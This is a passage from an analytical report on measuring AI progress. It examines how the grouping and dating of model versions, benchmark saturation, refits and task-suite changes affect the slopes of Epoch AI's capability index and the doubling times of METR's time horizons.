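Dating each model by its last version puts two other models on the frontier. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all move to autumn 2024, so Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B now count as setting records, although neither was the best model when it came out. The frontier now has nine points, and the slope is 6.90.

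Nearly all of the difference between these slopes comes from GPT-4. Its March 2023 version scored 126.19 and its June 2023 version scored 121.92. Merging them under the later date pairs the March score with the June date. If each entry instead gets the date of its best-scoring version, GPT-4 stays in March, the other frontier points stay the same, and the slope falls to 5.85.

| Grouping | Frontier points | Slope, points a year (arithmetic) | Best non-reasoning score on 1 July 2024 |
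|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's separate versions | 10 | 6.4 | 130.0 |
| Merged, date of first version | 8 | 6.4 | 134.3 |
| Merged, date of last version | 9 | 6.9 | 127.6 |
| Merged, date of best version | 9 | 5.9 | 127.6 |

GPT-4 has this much influence because it is almost the only data point at the start of the period. In Epoch's original fit, the average date of the ten data points is 9 July 2024. GPT-4 is 483 days earlier and accounts for 58% of the sum of squared deviations from that average. Without GPT-4, the slope is 10.8 points a year. A merged Gemini 1.5 Pro dated May 2024 has little effect on the slope because it is less than two months from the average date.

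The grouping has a larger effect on the apparent state of the art. On 1 July 2024, the best non-reasoning score ranges from 127.6 to 134.3 depending on the rule, a difference of about a year of progress at 6.4 points a year.

### Pro models and the frontier since o1-mini

The 13 frontier points from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 give a calculated slope of 14.2 points a year, consistent with the 14 that Epoch reports. Five are OpenAI Pro models: o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch gives each its own entry because its name differs from the standard model's. Someone who regards Pro as a more powerful setting of the same model would merge the two entries.

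Merging the standard and Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 doesn't change the frontier, because each pair came out on the same day and the running maximum already keeps only the better model. The other two Pro models came out later than their standard versions, o3-pro by 55 days and GPT-5 Pro by 61. Merging them into o3 and GPT-5 raises o3's score by 0.45 points and GPT-5's by 0.29, and removes two data points from the frontier. The slope hardly changes, from 14.2 to 14.1.

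Excluding Pro models has a larger effect. The standard versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 then enter the frontier, scoring 1.8 to 3.0 points lower than their Pro versions. The slope falls to 13.2 because the lower scores are mostly near the end of the line, while the early scores stay the same. This lower slope may be more useful to readers interested in ordinary products, and the higher slope to those interested in the best available system.

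The published 90% intervals for the slopes don't account for uncertainty about how to group and date model versions. Epoch AI calculated them by refitting the trend to 500 resamples of the index. Resampling varies the scores and can change which models set records, but it doesn't merge entries or change their dates.

An extreme grouping would treat everything from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, including the Codex and Pro models, as one model released on 7 August 2025, with the score of 161.71 that GPT-5.5 Pro reached in April 2026. The index frontier would then jump 14 points in a day, and the state of the art in August 2025 would appear to be 161.7 instead of 150.0. Gemini 3 Pro, which set a record in November 2025, would never hold the record.

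Even so, the slope rises only to 15.7 points a year, because Claude Fable 5 follows ten months later with a score less than one point higher and pulls down the end of the line. If a researcher had fitted the same data before Fable 5 came out, the slope would have been 22.6 points a year with the merged entry and 14.0 with separate ones. A merged entry dated earlier than its score distorts the slope most when it is the last point on the line.

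Moving the merged GPT-5 entry to April 2026 causes the opposite problem. The best score in August 2025 becomes o3-pro's 147.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 appear to set records that they did not hold at the time. The slope becomes 13.3.

| Treatment | Frontier points | Slope, points a year (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's entries | 13 | 14.2 |
| o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro folded into o3 and GPT-5 | 11 | 14.1 |
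| All OpenAI Pro models excluded | 11 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 merged, August 2025 | 7 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 merged, April 2026 | 10 | 13.3 |

### How long each model led

The time each model spends at the top of the same index is a simpler measure of the pace of releases. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that GPT-4 led for roughly a year, longer than any model since. The second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

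The September table also shows 17 changes of leader, starting with Claude 3 Opus overtaking GPT-4. The 16 completed leads after GPT-4's lasted a median of 48 days. Only nine of the 17 changes put a different developer in the lead. In the other eight, an OpenAI model replaced an earlier OpenAI model.

Small differences in grouping change these counts:

| Treatment | Changes of leader | Longest lead after GPT-4 |
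|---|---|---|
| Epoch's entries | 17 | o1, 104 days |
| o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro folded into o3 and GPT-5 | 15 | o3, 113 days |
| All OpenAI Pro models excluded | 15 | o3, 113 days |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 merged, August 2025 | 11 | GPT-5, 306 days |

All figures in the table are calculated from the September scores. Merging the two Pro models with their standard versions removes 12% of the changes and puts o3 second, behind GPT-4, but lowers the slope by less than 1%. The extreme grouping reduces the number of changes by about a third and raises the slope by about a tenth.

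GPT-5 Pro's narrow lead over GPT-5 added as much to the count as o1's six-point lead over o1-mini. In a fitted line, a record set a few weeks after the previous one and barely above it adds little information, so merging the two does little harm. The length of time a model leads also depends on the dates used for the start and end of its lead. o1 led for 98, 104 or 113 days, depending on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro's release is dated 25 March, 31 March or 9 April 2025.

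The claim that GPT-4 led for longest is more robust, though it too depends on listing versions separately. The entry for GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023) scored 125.98 in the September table, 0.21 points less than GPT-4. If it had scored just above GPT-4, GPT-4's lead would have ended after 317 days using Epoch's January date for that entry, or after 237 days using the November date. Either lead would still be more than twice as long as o1's.

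METR's time horizons, which Epoch AI published alongside its December table, are 8.6 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo and 5.4 minutes for the original GPT-4, though the intervals overlap widely. Among the models in that data, GPT-4 led for 237 days and GPT-4 Turbo for the next 227. If both counted as GPT-4, GPT-4 would have led for 464 days.

A refit can also change the leaders without any change in grouping. In a version of Epoch AI's table from around May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.63 and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.89, which made Gemini 3.1 Pro the leader for two weeks in early 2026. In the September table, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 154.61 and never leads. Claude Fable 5 moved the other way, from 0.29 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the July table to 0.77 points ahead in September, which added the 17th change of leader.

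## How many benchmarks become one number

Epoch AI estimates all models' ECI scores together from a table of benchmark results, so a new result for one model can change another model's score. The table has to combine many benchmarks because each one eventually saturates. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Akhtar and colleagues found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

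### The formula behind the index

In the ECI, a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on one number for the model and two for the benchmark:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

- m is a model and b is a benchmark. The score is a share between 0 and 1.
- C_m is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI score once Epoch has set the scale.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%.
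- α_b is the benchmark's steepness, which determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. Epoch calls it the benchmark slope.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI and WeirdML the same difficulty, 145.4, but sets the steepness at 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A model with a capability score of 150 therefore has an expected score of σ(0.21 × (150 − 145.4)) = σ(0.966), or 72%, on ARC-AGI. On WeirdML, its expected score is σ(0.08 × 4.6), or 59%.

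The formula also shows what saturation does to a trend. The next table assumes that capability rises by exactly 10 points every year and calculates the scores that follow:

| Year | Capability | ARC-AGI | WeirdML | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 4% | 23% | 13% |
| 1 | 140 | 24% | 39% | 32% |
| 2 | 150 | 72% | 59% | 66% |
| 3 | 160 | 96% | 76% | 86% |
| 4 | 170 | 99% | 88% | 94% |

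ARC-AGI scores rise by about 20 percentage points in the first year, 48 in the second and less than 4 in the fourth. Someone who followed only this benchmark would see progress speed up and then nearly stop, although capability grew at a constant rate.

Solving the formula for capability gives C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α, where *s* is the observed score. A model that scores 80% on ARC-AGI and 60% on WeirdML has an implied capability of 152.0 on ARC-AGI and 150.5 on WeirdML. Minimising the squared errors in the two scores gives a combined estimate of about 151.6. This is closer to the ARC-AGI value because a benchmark's influence is roughly proportional to the square of αs(1 − s), the amount by which the expected score changes per point of capability. At a score of 95%, s(1 − s) is 0.0475, compared with 0.25 at 50%, so the benchmark has less than 4% of the influence it would have at 50%. A saturated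 benchmark can therefore stay in the table, because it barely affects the capability estimates of models that score near 100% on it.

### Joining tests that overlap only in part

We can compare two models through one shared test even if their other tests differ. Suppose that model A scores 50% on a medium test, model B scores 80% on it, and all tests have a steepness of 0.1. B's capability is then ln(0.8/0.2)/0.1 = 13.9 points above A's. If B also scores 30% on a hard test, that test's difficulty is 8.5 points above B's capability and 22.3 points above A's. The formula predicts that A would score about 10% on the hard test, which A never took.

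Ho and colleagues made such comparisons for all 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. To ensure enough overlap, they dropped every model with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. Their program starts with all capabilities and difficulties at 0 and every steepness at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed scores. A small penalty on large values keeps poorly determined estimates from becoming extreme.

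The scores alone cannot determine the zero point or the unit of the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does halving all of them while doubling every steepness. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of everyday language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1, which left 253 numbers to estimate.

The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it doesn't assume that later models are better. Ho and colleagues used the dates afterwards to estimate that the frontier had risen by 0.55 units a year since the start of 2023 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at high effort are 0.84 units apart on their scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so that rate corresponds to roughly 13 ECI points a year (95% interval 11 to 16).

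The fitted scale predicts individual scores moderately well. In a test that held back a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest, the mean squared error was 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 10 percentage points. Ho and colleagues also changed several parts of the method to see whether the results held:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop benchmarks at random, 100 times | Median slope 0.54, with 95% of slopes between 0.43 and 0.64 |
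| Add models from before 2023 | Slope 0.42, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.46 |
| Replace the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% | Nearly the same prediction error |
| Use a different benchmark to set the scale | Little change in estimated capabilities |
| Admit models with fewer benchmarks | Similar capabilities, with more outliers |

The starting date affects the slope more than randomly removing benchmarks does. Ho and colleagues prefer to start in 2023 because they have few models from earlier years. That is a good reason to distrust the older scores, but anyone who quotes 0.55 units a year should also state the period it covers.

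Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to particular benchmarks. They compared nine recent benchmarks on which at least one large developer had reported a score with ten on which none had. Capability estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two or three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size. With so few benchmarks, the comparison could have missed a modest effect. It also measured the average gap across models, but only a gap that grows over time would make the trend steeper.

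### The index in 2026

According to its *Overview*, Epoch AI used 41 benchmarks in June 2026. By September, it was using 59 and reporting scores for 264 models. The formula is the same as in the paper, but the fit is now Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best one. For each model, Epoch AI reports the average of that range as the score and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of the interval. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

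The Bayesian fit also gives each benchmark its own noise level, σ_b. The standard deviation of a score is 2σ_b√(s(1 − s)), where *s* is now the expected score. This standard deviation is largest when the expected score is 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, whereas the least-squares method assumed errors of similar size at every score.

Under the usual approximation, a score's influence is the square of its sensitivity to capability divided by its variance:

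α²s²(1 − s)² / (4σ_b²s(1 − s)) = α²s(1 − s) / (4σ_b²)

By this measure, a benchmark on which a model scores 95% has about 19% of the influence of one on which it scores 50%, up from less than 4% under least squares. Nearly saturated benchmarks therefore have more effect on the scores of frontier models. Undetected errors in the answer key also matter more, because they can keep a model at 95% when it would otherwise have scored 98%.

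### Uneven test records

The formula gives each model a single capability score, although models are better at some tasks than others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and often worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite. A Claude model tested mainly on coding would therefore receive too high a capability score, and an apparent advance could come from the choice of tests.

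Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* illustrates the size of this effect by recalculating models' capabilities from mathematics or software benchmarks alone, while leaving the benchmarks' difficulty and steepness unchanged. In one hypothetical example, a model scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. At 14 points a year, that five-point difference is about four months of frontier progress. The general index also leaves some skills almost untested. It includes so few cybersecurity benchmarks that Epoch added 34 others to build a separate cybersecurity index.

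Missing scores do less harm than one might expect from how many there are, provided that the gaps are unrelated to how a model would have performed relative to the formula's prediction. For example, few people run a 2023 model on a 2026 benchmark, but the fit can handle that gap because it estimates how hard the newer benchmark is. The fit cannot correct for selective reporting by developers. Suppose a model's scores on eight benchmarks deviate from the prediction by random amounts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the developer published only the four best results relative to the prediction, they would average about 7 percentage points above it. That would add about 1.5 points to the model's index score if all four benchmarks resembled ARC-AGI and about 3.6 if they resembled WeirdML.

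Whole models can also be missing from the index. In its current *Methodology*, Epoch AI requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for guessing and known errors. A very strong model may score above 90% on most of its tests and so have no index value until someone tests it on harder ones. Epoch AI gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example of a model with a cybersecurity score but no general one. The rule keeps poorly measured models out of the trend, but the trend may then show an advance late or not at all.

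### Old links and new benchmarks

The oldest benchmarks barely affect the scores of today's best models, but they help determine how far apart the generations are, so it matters who reported the results on them. For *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a separate capability scale, mostly from Epoch's data, to measure how quickly the price of AI services has fallen at constant quality. Ten benchmarks link older and newer models on that scale. Developers reported 40% of the scores on those ten, compared with 19% on the others.

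Six of the ten benchmarks gave results that differed between older and newer models in a way consistent with contamination (test questions leaking into training data). When Zhu removed those six, the ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the distances between models were less stable. Under two of three methods of handling measurement error, the part of the price decline that came from rising capability fell to about half. Under the third, the change was smaller, with an interval that included zero.

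A trend slope depends on the distances between models' scores, so a plausible ranking is weak evidence that the slope is right. The same removal might affect the ECI less, because Zhu's scale fixes the benchmarks that link model generations first and then fits everything else around them, and the ECI does not. When Ho and colleagues removed benchmarks at random, their slope stayed almost unchanged, but random removal rarely takes out most of the linking benchmarks at once.

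New benchmarks cause a different problem. When every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, many combinations of difficulty and steepness fit equally well. A score of 2% for a model with an estimated capability of 150 is consistent with a steepness of 0.21 and a difficulty of 168.5, or with a steepness of 0.08 and a difficulty of 198.6. If the next model scores 30%, the first combination puts its capability at 164.5 and the second at 188.0. That model's scores on other benchmarks will rule out most of this range, but capability estimates are still less certain for the first models to do well on a very hard benchmark, and these are often the models that set records. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

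Benchmarks also change when their makers find mistakes. The original FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its first three tiers and 40% of those in its fourth. Epoch AI rescales the old scores so that the highest achievable result counts as 100%, which turns a score of 27% on the first three tiers into 27/0.57, or 47%. The index treats the original and corrected versions as separate benchmarks. If a model has taken both, the index uses only its corrected score, so no model in the fit has a score on both versions. Models tested before the correction can therefore be compared with those tested after it only through other benchmarks.

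Counting only the corrected score avoids giving the same questions twice the weight. Ho and colleagues point out that dividing one benchmark into two similar halves would double their weight in the same way. Related benchmarks can still have a similar effect, because skills covered by several benchmarks count for more than skills covered by one. The September list, for example, includes both OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0.

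### Why old scores move

Benchmark difficulties and model capabilities are estimated together, so a new result on a benchmark changes its estimated difficulty, which in turn changes the estimated capability of every model tested on it. Epoch AI describes these shifts as slight.

All scores in a trend should come from the same fit. Kimi K2's score rose 5.5 points between its launch table and the December table, and new results for the model may account for part of that gain. Comparing its launch score with a newer model's December score would count the whole gain as progress, nearly five months' worth at 14 points a year. A forecast of a future ECI value has the same weakness, because the scale will have shifted by the time someone checks it. Forecasting the gap between two named models avoids part of the problem, although a refit can change gaps as well.

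### METR's time horizon as an input

Researchers often check one measure of progress against another, and the ECI's usual companion is METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues made this comparison before the two shared any data. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both a capability estimate and a time horizon, then tested it on the rest:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The fit had an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect prediction), compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. According to the formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability (ln 2/3.69). That is about 4.5 ECI points, close to the 5 that Epoch gave at launch. If capability grew by 0.55 units a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

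METR's time horizons and Epoch's index are no longer separate measures. METR's results were not an input when Epoch launched the index in late 2025, and they are not among the 38 benchmarks in the paper. By September 2026, Epoch AI listed METR Time Horizons among the index's outside leaderboards. Epoch may have added them when it expanded the index from 41 to 59 benchmarks that summer. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the horizons come directly from METR's analysis.

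Agreement between the current ECI and METR's trend is therefore not independent evidence. The overlap may be small, because METR supplies only one of the 59 benchmarks and tests relatively few models, but it could matter more for a model with only four or five scores. Refitting the index without METR's results would show how much of the agreement remains. Any remaining agreement could still have a cause other than general progress, such as developers training their models heavily on the kinds of software tasks that both measures include.

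### Fixed weights and principal components

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses a simpler method. Its Intelligence Index is an average with weights chosen in advance:

index(m) = Σ w_b × score(m, b), with Σ w_b = 1

Anyone with the scores can recalculate the average, and adding a model does not change the other models' values. But every model needs a score on every benchmark, and the average rises more slowly as scores approach the maximum. In the earlier table, the average of ARC-AGI and WeirdML rises by 34 percentage points in the second year and by 8 in the fourth, although capability grows by the same amount in both years.

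The remedy is to bring in harder tests, but then new scores aren't comparable with old ones. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3 in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 61 to 53, so a chart that mixed the two versions would show a decline for a model that hadn't changed. Recalculating older models' scores under the new version would fix this, as long as someone can still run those models. The ECI can add a harder benchmark without such a drop because it estimates the benchmark's difficulty separately, but this also means its scores change at every refit.

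A third method, principal component analysis, calculates the weights from the scores themselves. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, borrowed it from research on human intelligence, where people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The method first rescales each benchmark's scores to have the same average and spread, then finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Krakauer calls the result a model's G-score.

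The method in this form needs a score for every model on every benchmark. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the possible scores were available, so the G-score uses the 19 models with results on all five of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. The first component explains 90% of the variation, and the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, between 0.44 and 0.46. The G-score is therefore close to a plain average of the rescaled scores, and it flattens as the benchmarks saturate.

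The method of combining scores can strongly affect the apparent acceleration in AI progress around September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. On Krakauer's scale, GPT-4 scores 58, GPT-4o scores 86 and o1-preview scores the maximum of 100. Scores rose about 1.7 times as fast from GPT-4o to o1-preview as from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The same calculation on the scale of Ho and colleagues gives a factor of about 8, with o1-mini, released on the same day, in place of o1-preview. Both scales show faster progress, but a scale on which most tests are nearly solved leaves little room for the later gain. Calculations from three models illustrate this effect but are too crude to measure an acceleration.

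The 90% figure is also weaker evidence for the single-number assumption than it seems, because later models do better than early ones on every benchmark, which alone makes the scores rise together. When Krakauer analysed each period separately using four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% from September 2024 onwards. The drop could mean that models have become more specialised, so one number describes them less well. But the later figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer warns that such a small sample cannot confirm this.

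### Estimating capability from solved tasks

All of these indices eventually need harder tests, which are slow and expensive to build. Researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions examined a possible substitute in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*. Two models that both solve a task may solve it differently, and their transcripts, the records of their work, might show which one is more capable.

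To simulate saturation, the researchers grouped models by half-year of release and used one group to predict the capabilities of the next. They treated a task as saturated if the three strongest earlier models had all solved it. The prediction methods received only transcripts of correct solutions to these tasks, and the researchers measured the capability to be predicted on the remaining, harder tasks. The main test covered 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026 and used tasks from science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

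The best method had a language model compare transcripts in pairs. Its mean squared error was 0.26, 5.3 times lower than the baseline's. Scoring transcripts one at a time gave an error of 1.01, and using simple features such as length gave 0.86. Neither was significantly better than the baseline in the main statistical test. Removing the models' written reasoning from the transcripts made the pairwise predictions three to four times worse in coding, cybersecurity and science.

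The baseline was easy to beat because it gave every new model the average capability of the earlier models and so ignored any progress. The result shows that solved tasks still contain information about capability, but a comparison with a simple extrapolation of the previous trend would better show how useful that information is.

The method was also unreliable in the cases that matter most for estimating trends. Over a longer history, pairwise comparison failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests in mathematics and science. Predictions calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which solved problems in a new way. An index that relied on these predictions would have understated progress at that point.

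## Which models METR tests and which enter its trend

Epoch AI uses models' scores to estimate how hard each benchmark is. METR measures difficulty by the time a skilled person needs for a task, so a new result for one model doesn't change any other model's score. But METR's trend is based on far fewer models than Epoch's index, and METR decides which models are worth testing.

### From task results to a time horizon

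As of early 2026, METR's task suite contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays professionals to attempt the task and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as its length. A task that took one person two hours and another eight hours therefore counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, its researchers estimate the length. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, reported that how long a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

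Each model attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a separate logistic curve for each model:

p(t) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

- t is the time a person needs for the task.
- p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success on a task of that length.
- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and p is 50%.
- β is the steepness, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
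- σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch uses in the ECI.

The same curve gives the 80% time horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two values imply a steepness β of about 0.58. On that curve, the model succeeds on 85% of 15-minute tasks and 28% of 24-hour tasks, so a model with a horizon of nearly five hours can still fail many much shorter tasks.

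To find h and β, METR maximises a weighted log-likelihood:

Σ w(S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p))

Here *S* is the share of attempts that succeeded on a task and *w* is the task's weight. The weight is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. METR computes the confidence interval by refitting the curve many times on resampled families, tasks and attempts.

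### One version in one scaffold

METR measures each time horizon for one model version, run at a chosen reasoning setting in one scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers choose and adjust the scaffold on a small development set of tasks, then run the model on a separate, larger test set. Using separate tasks avoids most of the upward bias in Epoch's best-result rule, as does rerunning a winning setting before reporting its score.

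The choice of scaffold still matters. In January 2026, METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To check the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems:

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria, minutes | Horizon in Inspect, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
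| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates in the two systems, and both did better in Vivaria. METR suspects that the prompts and other parts of the old scaffold suited these two models slightly better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third, but METR found no significant difference in its success rate.

METR also keeps dated versions apart. Its list from March 2026 has separate entries for three versions of GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both o1-preview and o1. The two oldest versions of GPT-4 show how fragile a record can be when the versions are this close:

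| Version | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (interval 2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |

The November version beat the March version by 57% on the old suite and by six seconds on the new one. A running maximum counts any lead over earlier models as a record, however small, so it marks the November version as a record on both suites.

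### Which models METR tests

METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. Testing a model takes at least one to two weeks, and METR prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of risk from autonomous AI. It also tests some models to answer research questions or out of curiosity. METR publishes its estimate for a model once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate.

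The trend line uses only models that were state of the art when they came out. In the old suite, 17 of 33 models met that condition. When METR introduced the new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated only 14 models, of which 11 were state of the art. It left some models out because they were far from the frontier at release and so were unlikely to change the trend.

That reasoning is sound for a frontier line unless METR misjudges and skips a model that would have set a record. In mid-2026, METR listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among recent models without a time horizon. GPT-5.5 Pro had set a record on Epoch's index in April, so METR's series may be missing a frontier point from that spring.

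The requirement that METR be confident in an estimate could also exclude some of the strongest models, which are the hardest to measure because they solve nearly all the tasks in the suite. A sample chosen this way is of little use for other questions, such as how far a typical release trails the best one.

### Old models in the new series

The early part of the trend depends on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with horizons of about 2, 9 and 36 seconds. METR uses davinci-002, which OpenAI released in 2023 to replace the original GPT-3 models, as a stand-in for GPT-3. METR plots the result at GPT-3's date, May 2020, presumably to show what was possible then. Epoch's old entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro also seems to have paired a later model's score with an earlier model's date, but the September version of Gemini 1.5 Pro was an improvement, whereas davinci-002 is supposed to resemble the model it replaced.

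METR did not run these three models on the new suite because doing so would have required major changes to the scaffold. Its trend since 2019 therefore combines old estimates for the three early models with new estimates for the rest. The new estimates also differ slightly in method, because METR tested o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks but in the old software, before OpenAI withdrew them.

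| Start of the fit | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (interval 162 to 223) | 196 days (hybrid series) |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new suite has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer (31, up from 14). It lowered the estimates for the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. Because the earlier estimates fell and the later ones rose, the trend since 2023 is 26% steeper than with the old suite, and the doubling time is a fifth shorter. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

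The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same because both fits include the same three early points, whose distance from the average date gives them a large influence on the slope. The unchanged doubling time is therefore weak evidence that the two suites agree on recent progress.

The starting date strongly affects forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite. By the end of 2026, that horizon would grow to about 22 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 45 hours with 131 days and 122 hours with 89 days. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, described making such a choice in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised the forecast to 24 because recent progress might be faster. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus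 4.6, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

### How far one model can move the slope

A simple reconstruction shows how few models determine the recent slope. The next table uses six models that set records between May 2024 and November 2025. Five of the horizons come from METR's January update. The sixth, about 40 minutes for o1, comes from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. An ordinary least-squares line through the logarithms of these horizons gives a doubling time of 92 days, close to METR's 89. The last column gives the result when one model is missing:

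| Model | Release date | Horizon, minutes | Doubling time without it, days (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 5 | 114 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 40 | 90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 92 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 82 |

The four models in the middle have little effect on the estimated doubling time. GPT-4o accounts for 49% of the squared deviations from the average date, and Claude Opus 4.5 for 34%. If GPT-4o had kept its old estimate of 9.2 minutes, the doubling time would be 106 days. So most of the apparent speed-up in the post-2024 trend between METR's old and new suites could come from lowering one weak model's estimate by about four minutes.

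Adding the two GPT-4 versions from 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days, the same as METR's. Merging them into one entry with the better score and the earlier date would give 138 days. Keeping them separate and also adding GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 gives 190 days. Dating davinci-002, the stand-in for GPT-3, to 2023 would remove it from the frontier, because GPT-4 was already far ahead. That would change the doubling time only slightly, to 185 days, but it would lower the apparent state of the art in 2021 from 9 seconds to 2.

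The table also shows an uneven pace. The horizon doubled three times in the 206 days from GPT-4o to o1, or once every 69 days, and three times in the 354 days from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, or once every 118 days. One explanation is that o1 was OpenAI's first full reasoning model and was much better than its predecessors. The tasks are another possible explanation.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat across tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o's horizon was within the flat range and o1's was above it, so a modest gain in ability could have produced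 a large gain in horizon. This would make the doubling time since 2024 a poor guide to later progress. The analysis cannot establish how much of o1's gain was real, because the change in training coincided with the flat range.

### The correction of March 2026

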